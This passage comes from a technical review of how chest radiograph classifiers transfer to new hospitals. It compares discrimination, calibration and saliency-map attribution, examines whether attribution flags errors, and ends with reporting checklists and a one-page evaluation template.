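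They then measured how the probes' confidence (the distance of the probability from 0.5) changed with depth. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, small objects had affected the later layers, and noise spread across the film had affected the earlier ones. On the NIH films, confidence stayed low until the 13th of the 16 blocks and then rose for positive films. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a localised shortcut such as a drain. But confidence also rose for positive films without a drain, and a pneumothorax is itself localised, so the late rise doesn't distinguish a shortcut from the disease.

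Their PadChest results give better evidence of a scanner effect. Philips scanners and another manufacturer's produced about equal numbers of test films, but 78 of the 82 films with a pneumothorax came from Philips scanners. The final probe's AUROC was 0.801 among Philips films, 0.852 among the others and 0.875 on all films together. The pooled figure could be that high only if the probe ranked Philips positives above the other manufacturer's negatives in at least 94% of pairs, compared with 80% for Philips negatives. Its scores therefore appear to carry information about the scanner, or about the kind of patient sent to each one.

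The final probes were also overconfident to some degree on all three tasks, despite overall AUROCs between 0.839 and 0.905. The calibration curves for pneumothorax on PadChest are unreliable because so few films were positive.

### A three-site test of maps as error warnings

An audit can succeed if the maps reveal a pattern across many films, but a warning has to be right about a single film whose true label the hospital doesn't know. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested the maps as warnings. Its DenseNet-121 and vision transformer, both trained on NIH data, scored 25,554 test films from the NIH, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR datasets. Each combination of a film and a finding counts as one decision, which gives 303,768 decisions per network.

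The researchers summarised each map by its enrichment, which compares the share of attribution inside the chest with the share of the image that the chest covers. Before the analysis, they specified three hypotheses:

1. For flags of the same finding, enrichment is lower at a new hospital.
2. Correct flags have higher enrichment than wrong ones.
3. Adding enrichment to the network's own confidence improves error detection at a new hospital.

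Both networks still ranked patients fairly well on the external data. The transformer's mean AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.803 on the CheXpert findings and rose from 0.817 to 0.886 on the VinDr-CXR findings, and the DenseNet's changed similarly. The NIH thresholds worked poorly on the external data. At CheXpert, the DenseNet's sensitivity for edema fell to 0.008, as it flagged only one of the 121 films with edema, and the transformer flagged none. The DenseNet's sensitivity for cardiomegaly fell from 0.409 to 0.136. But sensitivity rose for some findings, including atelectasis, for which the transformer's rose from 0.495 to 0.700.

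Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so a reliable warning would have been very useful.

### Localisation compared with radiologists

The researchers first checked whether the maps pointed at the abnormality. On the CheXpert films, a separate radiologist's mark fell inside the reference outline for 88.8% of 520 findings. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it for 57.5% of the findings with the DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer.

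The hit rates over all findings with a radiologist's mark were:

| Network | NIH (191 findings) | CheXpert (827) | VinDr-CXR (1,243) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.487 | 0.541 | 0.327 |
| Vision transformer | 0.188 | 0.368 | 0.224 |

The DenseNet had its lowest hit rate at VinDr-CXR, even though its mean AUROC rose there. The mix of findings probably explains part of the low hit rate. The peak of the DenseNet's map fell inside the box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 5.3% of pleural thickenings at VinDr-CXR. Pleural thickening has no label at CheXpert, and it is a thin target for a map of 10 by 10 positions.

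The DenseNet's hit rate at CheXpert was higher on the findings it flagged (0.687), which suggests that correct flags are often based on the abnormality. The transformer's hit rate on flagged findings was lower (0.151), which is another reason to distrust its Grad-CAM maps.

### Shifts that disappear when findings are pooled

Across all findings together, the DenseNet's median enrichment hardly changed between hospitals. It was 1.601 at the NIH, 1.592 at CheXpert and 1.591 at VinDr-CXR. For individual findings, however, it often fell. The table compares the NIH with CheXpert:

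| Finding | Share of NIH flags | Share of CheXpert flags | Median enrichment, NIH | Median enrichment, CheXpert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 3% | 7% | 1.935 | 1.705 | −0.230 |
| Consolidation | 11% | 22% | 1.813 | 1.703 | −0.110 |
| Atelectasis | 16% | 32% | 1.700 | 1.590 | −0.110 |
| Lesion | 11% | 13% | 1.620 | 1.638 | +0.018 |
| Effusion | 14% | 19% | 1.618 | 1.467 | −0.151 |
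| Pneumothorax | 7% | 5% | 1.512 | 1.318 | −0.193 |
| Infiltration | 22% | Not labelled | 1.441 | – | – |
| All flags | 100% | 100% | 1.601 | 1.592 | −0.010 |

Enrichment fell significantly for five of the six findings that could be compared, but a change in the mix of flagged findings roughly offset the effect on the overall median. Cardiomegaly, consolidation and atelectasis, which had the highest enrichment in the NIH data, made up 30% of the flags there and 61% in CheXpert. Infiltration, which had low enrichment, dropped out because CheXpert has no label for it.

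At VinDr-CXR, the DenseNet's enrichment fell significantly for four of ten findings and didn't rise significantly for any. The results therefore support the first hypothesis for this network, though not for every finding. Differences in framing could explain some of the falls.

Pooling findings can also create an apparent shift. The transformer's overall enrichment rose by 0.203 at CheXpert, by far the largest pooled change in the study. Among the six findings with enough flags to compare, only lesions had a significant rise (0.257), and atelectasis had a small fall. Infiltration made up 24% of the transformer's NIH flags and had a median enrichment of only 0.576, so its absence from CheXpert probably accounts for much of the pooled rise. At VinDr-CXR, the transformer's enrichment fell significantly for four findings and rose for two. A hospital that monitors average enrichment would notice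 a change but couldn't tell from it whether the network had become less reliable.

### Separating correct flags from wrong ones

To test the second hypothesis, the researchers used AUROC in a new way. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 again means chance. They compared enrichment with two measures of the network's confidence:

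- The margin is the distance between the film's logit and the logit of the decision threshold. A probability of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.30 gives a margin of 1.25.
- Mirror agreement measures how little the probability changes when the network scores a mirror image of the film.

They also fitted a logistic regression that combined the margin with mirror agreement, and another that added enrichment. To keep the test fair, they fitted both on half of the NIH test patients and evaluated them on the other half and on the external films. The table gives the error-detection AUROC for flags:

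| Network and test set | Flags (wrong) | Margin | Mirror agreement | Enrichment | Margin and mirror | Margin, mirror and enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 9,296 (5,908) | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 480 (226) | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet, VinDr-CXR | 1,160 (656) | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 9,603 (6,267) | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
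| Transformer, CheXpert | 679 (330) | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, VinDr-CXR | 1,502 (946) | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment was close to chance in every row except the one for the DenseNet at VinDr-CXR, where the margin still did better. The margin was the best single measure in five of the six rows. It is only a modest guide, because at 0.685 a wrong flag has a larger margin than a correct one in about three of every ten comparisons.

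Adding enrichment to the combined measure never helped much. The confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site, which rules out a useful improvement when a hospital calibrates the measure in advance on the source data. For the DenseNet at VinDr-CXR, adding enrichment reduced the AUROC by 0.023.

The difference is clearer in numbers of flags. At VinDr-CXR, 656 of the DenseNet's 1,160 flags were wrong. Suppose the hospital keeps only half of the flags:

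| Rule for keeping 580 flags | Wrong flags kept | Correct flags kept |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 328 | 252 |
| Highest enrichment | 292 | 288 |
| Largest margin | 244 | 336 |

Selecting by margin is the best of these rules, but it would discard 168 of the 504 correct flags. A hospital could instead use the margin to decide which flags a radiologist checks first. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

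### Why a weight fitted at the NIH pointed the wrong way

The combined measure used this formula, where each variable has been rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the NIH calibration films:

logit P(correct) = γ₀ + γ₁ × margin + γ₂ × mirror disagreement + γ₃ × enrichment

For the DenseNet's flags at the NIH, the fitted γ₃ was −0.071, so among flags with the same margin and mirror agreement, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong. At VinDr-CXR, the correct flags tended to have more concentrated maps, so the formula fitted at the NIH lowered scores for concentrated maps when it should have raised them. Refitting the formula on VinDr-CXR labels changed γ₃ to +0.348.

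LIME and SHAP gave similar results on samples of the films. The DenseNet's error-detection AUROC rose from 0.496 at the NIH to 0.600 at VinDr-CXR with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be specific to Grad-CAM.

Much of it probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose a network makes 100 flags for cardiomegaly, all with an enrichment of 1.9, and 100 for infiltration, all with an enrichment of 1.4. Within each finding, enrichment can't distinguish correct flags from incorrect ones. At one hospital, 20% of the cardiomegaly flags and 50% of the infiltration flags are correct, and the pooled error-detection AUROC is 0.34. At another hospital, the percentages are swapped, and the AUROC is 0.66. Enrichment seems to predict errors at both hospitals, in opposite directions, only because flags for one finding are correct more often than flags for the other.

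The study's results for individual findings fit this explanation. The DenseNet's median error-detection AUROC for a single finding was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 at VinDr-CXR, compared with pooled values of 0.484 and 0.618. Across the three sites, 20 combinations of finding and site had enough flags to test the DenseNet. Enrichment beat chance in three of them, and the margin did in 14. For the transformer, enrichment beat chance in none of 23 combinations, and the margin did in 18. These analyses were exploratory and many had wide confidence intervals, so enrichment might still help with a particular finding.

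Errors in the NIH labels could also contribute. If a report didn't mention a real abnormality, a correct flag counts as wrong, but its map will look like that of any other correct flag. This would make enrichment seem less useful at the NIH than it is. Label noise can't explain the whole result, though, because radiologists labelled the CheXpert films from the images, and enrichment was no better than chance there either. The change of view could also affect both the maps and the errors, because VinDr-CXR contains only PA films.

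Refitting the formula with local labels corrected the direction of enrichment's weight, but no refitted formula clearly improved the flags at any site. At VinDr-CXR, for example, adding enrichment to the refitted formula raised the DenseNet's error-detection AUROC by 0.009 (interval −0.008 to 0.024).

### Missed findings

A warning about flags can't help a patient whose finding the network missed. On CheXpert, the DenseNet raised 226 false flags but missed 595 of the 849 positive findings, largely because it used its NIH thresholds.

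For these unflagged decisions, the DenseNet's enrichment was informative, but in the opposite direction from the second hypothesis. Missed findings had more concentrated maps than true negatives in 70% of comparisons at CheXpert and 78% at VinDr-CXR. The researchers describe these as near misses, in which the network detected evidence in the chest but not enough to pass the threshold. The margin already contains most of this information. The DenseNet's class activation map adds up to the logit, apart from a constant, so a film just below the threshold usually has more positive evidence than a clearly negative one.

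When the formula was refitted with local labels, adding enrichment raised the error-detection AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at CheXpert, and by 0.024 for the DenseNet at VinDr-CXR. With the formula fitted at the NIH, the gains were at most 0.008. A hospital with enough local labels to refit the formula could also use them to reset its thresholds, as the saliency study recommends. For edema, resetting the threshold would be a more direct remedy, because the DenseNet still ranked the films fairly well.

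### When a wrong flag highlights a real abnormality

Another 2026 study, *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues), helps explain why wrong flags can have convincing maps. It audited three networks on VinDr-CXR and compared 1,528 integrated gradients maps with boxes that at least two of three radiologists had agreed on.

In some false positives, the network predicted the wrong finding on a film that did contain an abnormality. On these films, the maps put significantly more attribution on the abnormal region than expected by chance, with a pooled excess of 9.8%. A radiologist who looked only at the highlighted area could find a real abnormality there and wrongly accept the network's label for it. The map might still help a radiologist who treats it as a suggestion of where to look and makes the diagnosis independently.

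The networks also missed some findings that their attribution maps highlighted. This happened in 51.4% of the misses by Swin-B, a transformer, including every missed case of cardiomegaly. A highlight in the right place therefore doesn't show that the network gave the evidence enough weight.

Even on correct predictions, no network had more than 15.3% of its attribution, on average, inside the radiologists' boxes. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the boxes, because 15% would be a strong concentration if they covered 2% of the film but a weak one if they covered 12%.

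The evidence is weakest for the DenseNet. Its maps kept a correlation of 0.512 with the originals after Zain and colleagues randomised its weights, which they count as a marginal failure. The saliency study's DenseNet passed the same kind of test easily with Grad-CAM, so Elangovan and Ting's advice to name the attribution method applies here too. Zain and colleagues also examined only the finding the network scored highest, which excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis. They used a single dataset, so they didn't test whether maps become more or less misleading at a new hospital.

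Enrichment over one wide chest region can't detect such errors, and it would also miss a flag based on a chest drain. In the saliency study, fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's flags had an enrichment below 1. Narrower regions for each finding might work better. So might measuring how much attribution methods disagree, which the study mentions but didn't test.

A radiologist can also use more than a single number, and may at once reject a pneumothorax flag with a highlight over the heart, even if its enrichment is high. No radiologists used the maps in the saliency study, so it can't show how often this would happen. It cites a randomised study in which showing explanations to clinicians did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. A similar trial at a new hospital could give some radiologists the network's probability alone and others the probability with a map, then compare how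 many wrong flags each group accepts and how many correct ones it rejects.

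## Reporting the three measurements together

In August 2026, Mamun, Khansur and colleagues proposed that external tests should measure discrimination, calibration and attribution together. Their preprint, *Beyond Accuracy*, presents a network that pools its features under a predicted lung mask, to make its score depend more on the lungs. They trained it with three random seeds on the Shenzhen tuberculosis films and tested the frozen networks on the Montgomery films.

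| Measure | Result on Montgomery |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.908 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.753 |
| ECE | 0.168 |
| Containment in the lungs | 0.647 |

Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the tuberculosis and normal films, weighted by the number of each. Someone who saw only the AUROC would probably conclude that the network had transferred well. The F1 and ECE make that less clear, which is the reason to report all three measurements together.

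### What the Montgomery results can show

The preprint's abstract also gives an F1 of 0.96 and a containment of 0.71, but both come from a separate task, sorting films into four classes that include COVID-19. Comparing them with the Montgomery results would wrongly suggest that F1 fell by 21 points and containment by 6 because of the change of hospital. The correct baseline is the network's performance on Shenzhen films held out of training. This baseline is also needed to interpret the ECE of 0.168, which can show that the probabilities were wrong at Montgomery but not whether they were worse than at Shenzhen.

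Even a small difference in framing could explain the gap in containment. If the lungs cover 30% of the average COVID-19 film and 27% of the average Montgomery film, enrichment is 2.4 on both.

A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 0.96 for a single model with an AUROC of 0.908 on Montgomery's 58 tuberculosis films and 80 controls. Training models with more seeds doesn't narrow this interval much, because every model is tested on the same 138 films.

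The F1 is lower than we would expect from the AUROC. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, an AUROC of 0.908 allows a weighted F1 of about 0.83 at the best threshold. That would mean roughly 24 errors on 138 films, whereas the observed F1 of 0.753 means roughly 34. A poorly placed threshold could explain the ten extra errors, though some could also be due to chance.

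The ECE is above 0.14, which a perfectly calibrated model would rarely exceed on a set of this size with 15 bins, so it is probably not all noise. Tuberculosis is also more prevalent in the Shenzhen set, where *CheXpedition* (2020) lists 336 of 662 films (51%) as showing signs of it, compared with 42% at Montgomery. If that were the only change, a model calibrated at Shenzhen would give probabilities at most 9 points too high. Prevalence therefore probably explains only part of the error. A mean prediction or a calibration plot would show whether the probabilities were too high at all.

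### How the mask affects containment

High containment is less impressive in a network designed to use the lungs. An ordinary network averages its evidence over every position in the image. A network with a strict lung mask averages only over positions inside the mask:

z = b + Σᵢⱼ mᵢⱼMᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ mᵢⱼ

Here mᵢⱼ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and Mᵢⱼ is the class activation map from earlier. Positions outside the mask add nothing to the score, so a map of each position's contribution has 100% containment whether the prediction is right or wrong.

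The earlier example of Film B shows the effect. Its map had the values −1 and 2 in the lungs and 1 and 6 outside, so 22% of the positive attribution lay in the lungs. Pooling the same features only over the lungs raises containment to 100% but lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.38, because most of the evidence lay outside them.

The result also depends on whether researchers compute the map before or after the mask. Applying Grad-CAM to Film B's features before the mask gives 22% again and highlights positions that no longer affect the score, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions. Applying it after the mask gives 100%. A soft mask, which reduces outside features without removing them, can give values in between. Researchers who report a containment of 0.647 therefore also need to report the layer, the method and the type of mask.

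*ORACLE-CT* (2026) illustrates the problem using CT scans. Its network pools evidence under a mask of the anatomy relevant to each label. Attention stayed inside that anatomy for correct positive predictions, and generally for wrong predictions too. The paper reasonably presents this as a check that the design works as intended, but the result doesn't show that the predictions are reliable.

A mask doesn't guarantee that the rest of the film has no effect on the prediction. Each value in the last layer can depend on pixels well outside the square of the image it corresponds to, so a metal marker beside the shoulder could influence features inside the lung mask while containment stayed high. If the same predicted mask is used for both pooling and scoring, a mask that leaves out a diseased part of the lung will distort the prediction without lowering containment.

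Researchers could separate the effect of the mask with three controls:

1. Train the same network without the mask, and compare both containment and external AUROC. *ORACLE-CT* includes the AUROC part of this comparison, with average pooling, attention without a mask and attention under a mask on three CT datasets.
2. Score containment against lung outlines drawn by hand.
3. Replace the area outside the lungs with the same area from another patient's film, and measure how much the logit changes.

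The third is the most direct, because it tests what the network uses without relying on an attribution map.

The preprint *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* reports as its main result that attribution stayed largely stable on external data while calibration got worse. However, in a network with a lung mask, we would expect containment to be stable almost regardless of how well the network worked.

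### Other results on the same target

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reported a very different result on Montgomery. It trained an ensemble of five networks, each with a different seed, on TBX11K, a larger tuberculosis collection. The ensemble was nearly perfect on TBX11K's own validation films, but its AUROC was 0.629 on both Shenzhen and Montgomery.

The researchers then searched for near-duplicate films across the datasets. They found no identical files, but 249 pairs looked similar enough to be suspicious. They removed every film in doubt, including 166 from training and 109 from Shenzhen, and retrained the networks:

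| Test set | AUROC after removing near-duplicates |
|---|---|
| TBX11K validation | 0.999 |
| Shenzhen | 0.733 |
| Montgomery | 0.678 |

The gap between 0.678 and Mamun and colleagues' 0.908 is too large for the choice of test films to explain, since both studies used almost the same ones. The source data, networks and training all differed, so we can't tell which of these mattered. One possible explanation is that the Shenzhen and Montgomery datasets may have been prepared in unusually similar ways, because the NIH released both.

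The effect of retraining also varied a lot between seeds. The Montgomery AUROC rose by 0.033 on average, but the standard deviation of the change across the five seeds was 0.077, and the AUROC fell for two of them. Three seeds are not many if the results of Mamun and colleagues' network vary as much.

The result comes from one transfer between two small collections, for one disease, at prevalences far above those in most screening programmes. It can show that a high AUROC and a poor ECE can occur together, as earlier studies had also found, but not how often they do, or that containment usually stays stable when a network is applied to another hospital's data.

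### The argument for measuring all three

The better argument for joint reporting doesn't depend on this experiment. Some failures change one measurement and leave another alone:

| What goes wrong | AUROC | Calibration | Share of attribution in the chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new scanner lowers every logit equally | Unchanged | Worse | Can stay the same |
| The finding becomes rarer | Unchanged | Worse | Unchanged for each film |
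| A new scanner hides small abnormalities | Lower | Usually worse | Hard to predict |
| The network uses a corner marker that tracks illness at both hospitals | High | Can be good | Low at both |
| The network uses chest drains at both hospitals | High | Can be good | High at both |

The first two rows are backed by good evidence and give a strong reason to report calibration alongside AUROC, as well as a reason to test the threshold separately. Rafferty and Rajan found that F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve fell much more sharply than AUROC on outside data. They interpret the loss of specificity described earlier as systematic miscalibration, a reasonable guess that a calibration plot would test directly.

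The argument for attribution depends on the fourth row, where the evidence is thinner. In the audit of COVID-19 detectors by DeGrave and colleagues, AUROC had already fallen sharply on films from other hospitals, so the maps helped to explain a failure that the external test had found. A more convincing example would be a network that kept its AUROC and calibration at a new hospital, but whose maps showed a shortcut that an edit then confirmed.

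The last row shows why good results on all three measurements are not enough to pass a classifier. A network that recognises the treatment instead of the disease can still do well on all three. Detecting this failure requires a different test, such as computing sensitivity separately for patients with and without a chest drain.

### Individual films and audits

The saliency study found that attribution adds almost nothing to what the network's confidence already shows about a single X-ray, which is the main objection to including it.

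For flags, the correlation between enrichment and the margin was at most 0.15 in size for both networks, so enrichment did not simply duplicate confidence. But the separate information it provided had little to do with whether a flag was correct. The researchers' explanation is that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence is in the chest, just as it is in a true case. For the DenseNet, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags at all three sites. By contrast, keeping the more confident half of the flags lowered the share that were wrong by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site.

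The researchers conclude that hospitals should base monitoring on confidence. They also interpret Mamun and colleagues' result as showing the same separation between what explanations show and how reliable the decisions are. That separation supports arguments both for and against reporting attribution. If attribution and calibration change independently, neither can replace the other, so a report should include both. But if attribution stays the same while reliability falls, it's a poor guide to reliability, and a reader who sees a reassuring containment figure may trust the network too much.

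Both conclusions can be right, because attribution maps can be useful for auditing many films without being grounds to accept or reject the classifier's flag on a single film.

Enrichment needs no disease labels, so a hospital could run this kind of audit in the first weeks of use, before anyone has labelled enough films to measure AUROC or ECE. In the saliency study, the interval for the change in the DenseNet's median enrichment was about ±0.035 with 480 flags at CheXpert. With only 25 flags for one finding, it would be about ±0.15, assuming a similar spread. So 25 flags would be enough to detect a change as large as the fall of 0.230 for cardiomegaly, but not most of the smaller changes.

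A change in enrichment doesn't show whether the network has got better or worse. Like enrichment, the share of films flagged and the distribution of scores need no labels, but they take much less computation. The saliency study didn't test whether enrichment would reveal a problem at a hospital sooner than these simpler statistics, which is the comparison needed to justify routine monitoring with saliency maps.

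### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Two checklists cover most studies of this kind. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) has 27 items for any study that develops or evaluates a clinical prediction model. The *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* by Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) has 44 items for imaging studies.

| Topic | TRIPOD+AI | CLAIM 2024 |
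|---|---|---|
| External test | Covered, but not compulsory; describe how the evaluation data differ from the development data | Describe the external data, or note and justify the lack of a test |
| Discrimination | An example of what to measure | Use appropriate methods, such as ROC analysis "and/or calibration curves" |
| Calibration | An example of what to measure; describe any recalibration and report the results | An alternative or addition to ROC analysis |
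| Attribution | No item | If used, describe the method and its settings, and how the study validated it |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | Confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty |

Neither checklist requires all three measurements. A study could report an ROC curve without calibration or attribution maps and still follow CLAIM. TRIPOD+AI requires researchers to specify and justify every performance measure they use, but Collins and colleagues state that it doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model.

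TRIPOD+AI lists discrimination, calibration and clinical utility as examples of performance measures, but not attribution. For a hospital deciding whether to use a classifier, clinical utility, which net benefit measures, is arguably a more useful third measurement than containment.

FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline for AI in health care published in 2025, gives explanation more prominence. According to the saliency study, explainability is one of FUTURE-AI's six guiding principles. That principle does not by itself require measuring attribution on an external dataset, and showing a heatmap beside each prediction would be a weak way to follow it.

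CLAIM's requirement that researchers validate any explanation method they use is the most helpful of these here, though Tejani and colleagues don't specify how. For an attribution map, a sensible minimum would be a randomisation test, a second method that works differently and, if the network has an anatomical mask, a comparison without the mask.

### A one-page report

The template below combines these requirements with the methods from earlier sections. Researchers should fill in one copy per finding with results from the frozen model, and set the limits for a "bad" value before they run the test. If they later recalibrate the model or change the threshold, they should report the new results on a second copy.

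The rows are in the order they should be acted on. A mismatch in labels or image processing could explain a bad value in any later row, and recalibrating a network is pointless if it can't rank the patients.

| Measure | Source | Target | Interval | What a bad value calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, films and positive films | Held-out patients only | All eligible patients | None | Collect more positive films before drawing conclusions |
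| Labels, views and image processing | How each was produced | The same details | None | Correct any mismatch, or list it as a possible cause of every change below |
| AUROC | On matched labels | On the same labels | 95% for each value and for the change, resampling patients | Check the labels and images again; if they match, retrain on local films or choose another model |
| Sensitivity and specificity | At the chosen threshold | At the same threshold | 95% for each | If AUROC held up, reset the threshold on local labelled films |
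| Mean prediction and observed frequency | Both numbers | Both numbers | 95% for the difference | Find out whether prevalence, images or labels changed, then correct the intercept |
| Calibration plot, slope and ECE | With the number of bins | With the same bins | 95% for the slope; for ECE, also the range expected from a calibrated model | Refit the slope too, if there are enough positive films |
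| Net benefit | At the probability that would trigger action | At the same probability | 95% | Don't use the model for that decision until a correction has worked on new patients |
| Containment, region's share of the image, and enrichment | For flagged films, naming the method and layer | With the same method and region | 95% for the change in enrichment | Check masks and framing, look at the films, then edit the suspicious feature and rescore; don't overrule single flags |
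| Missed cases and false alarms | Number of each | Number of each | None | Ask a radiologist to look for a shared cause, such as one scanner or a treatment device |
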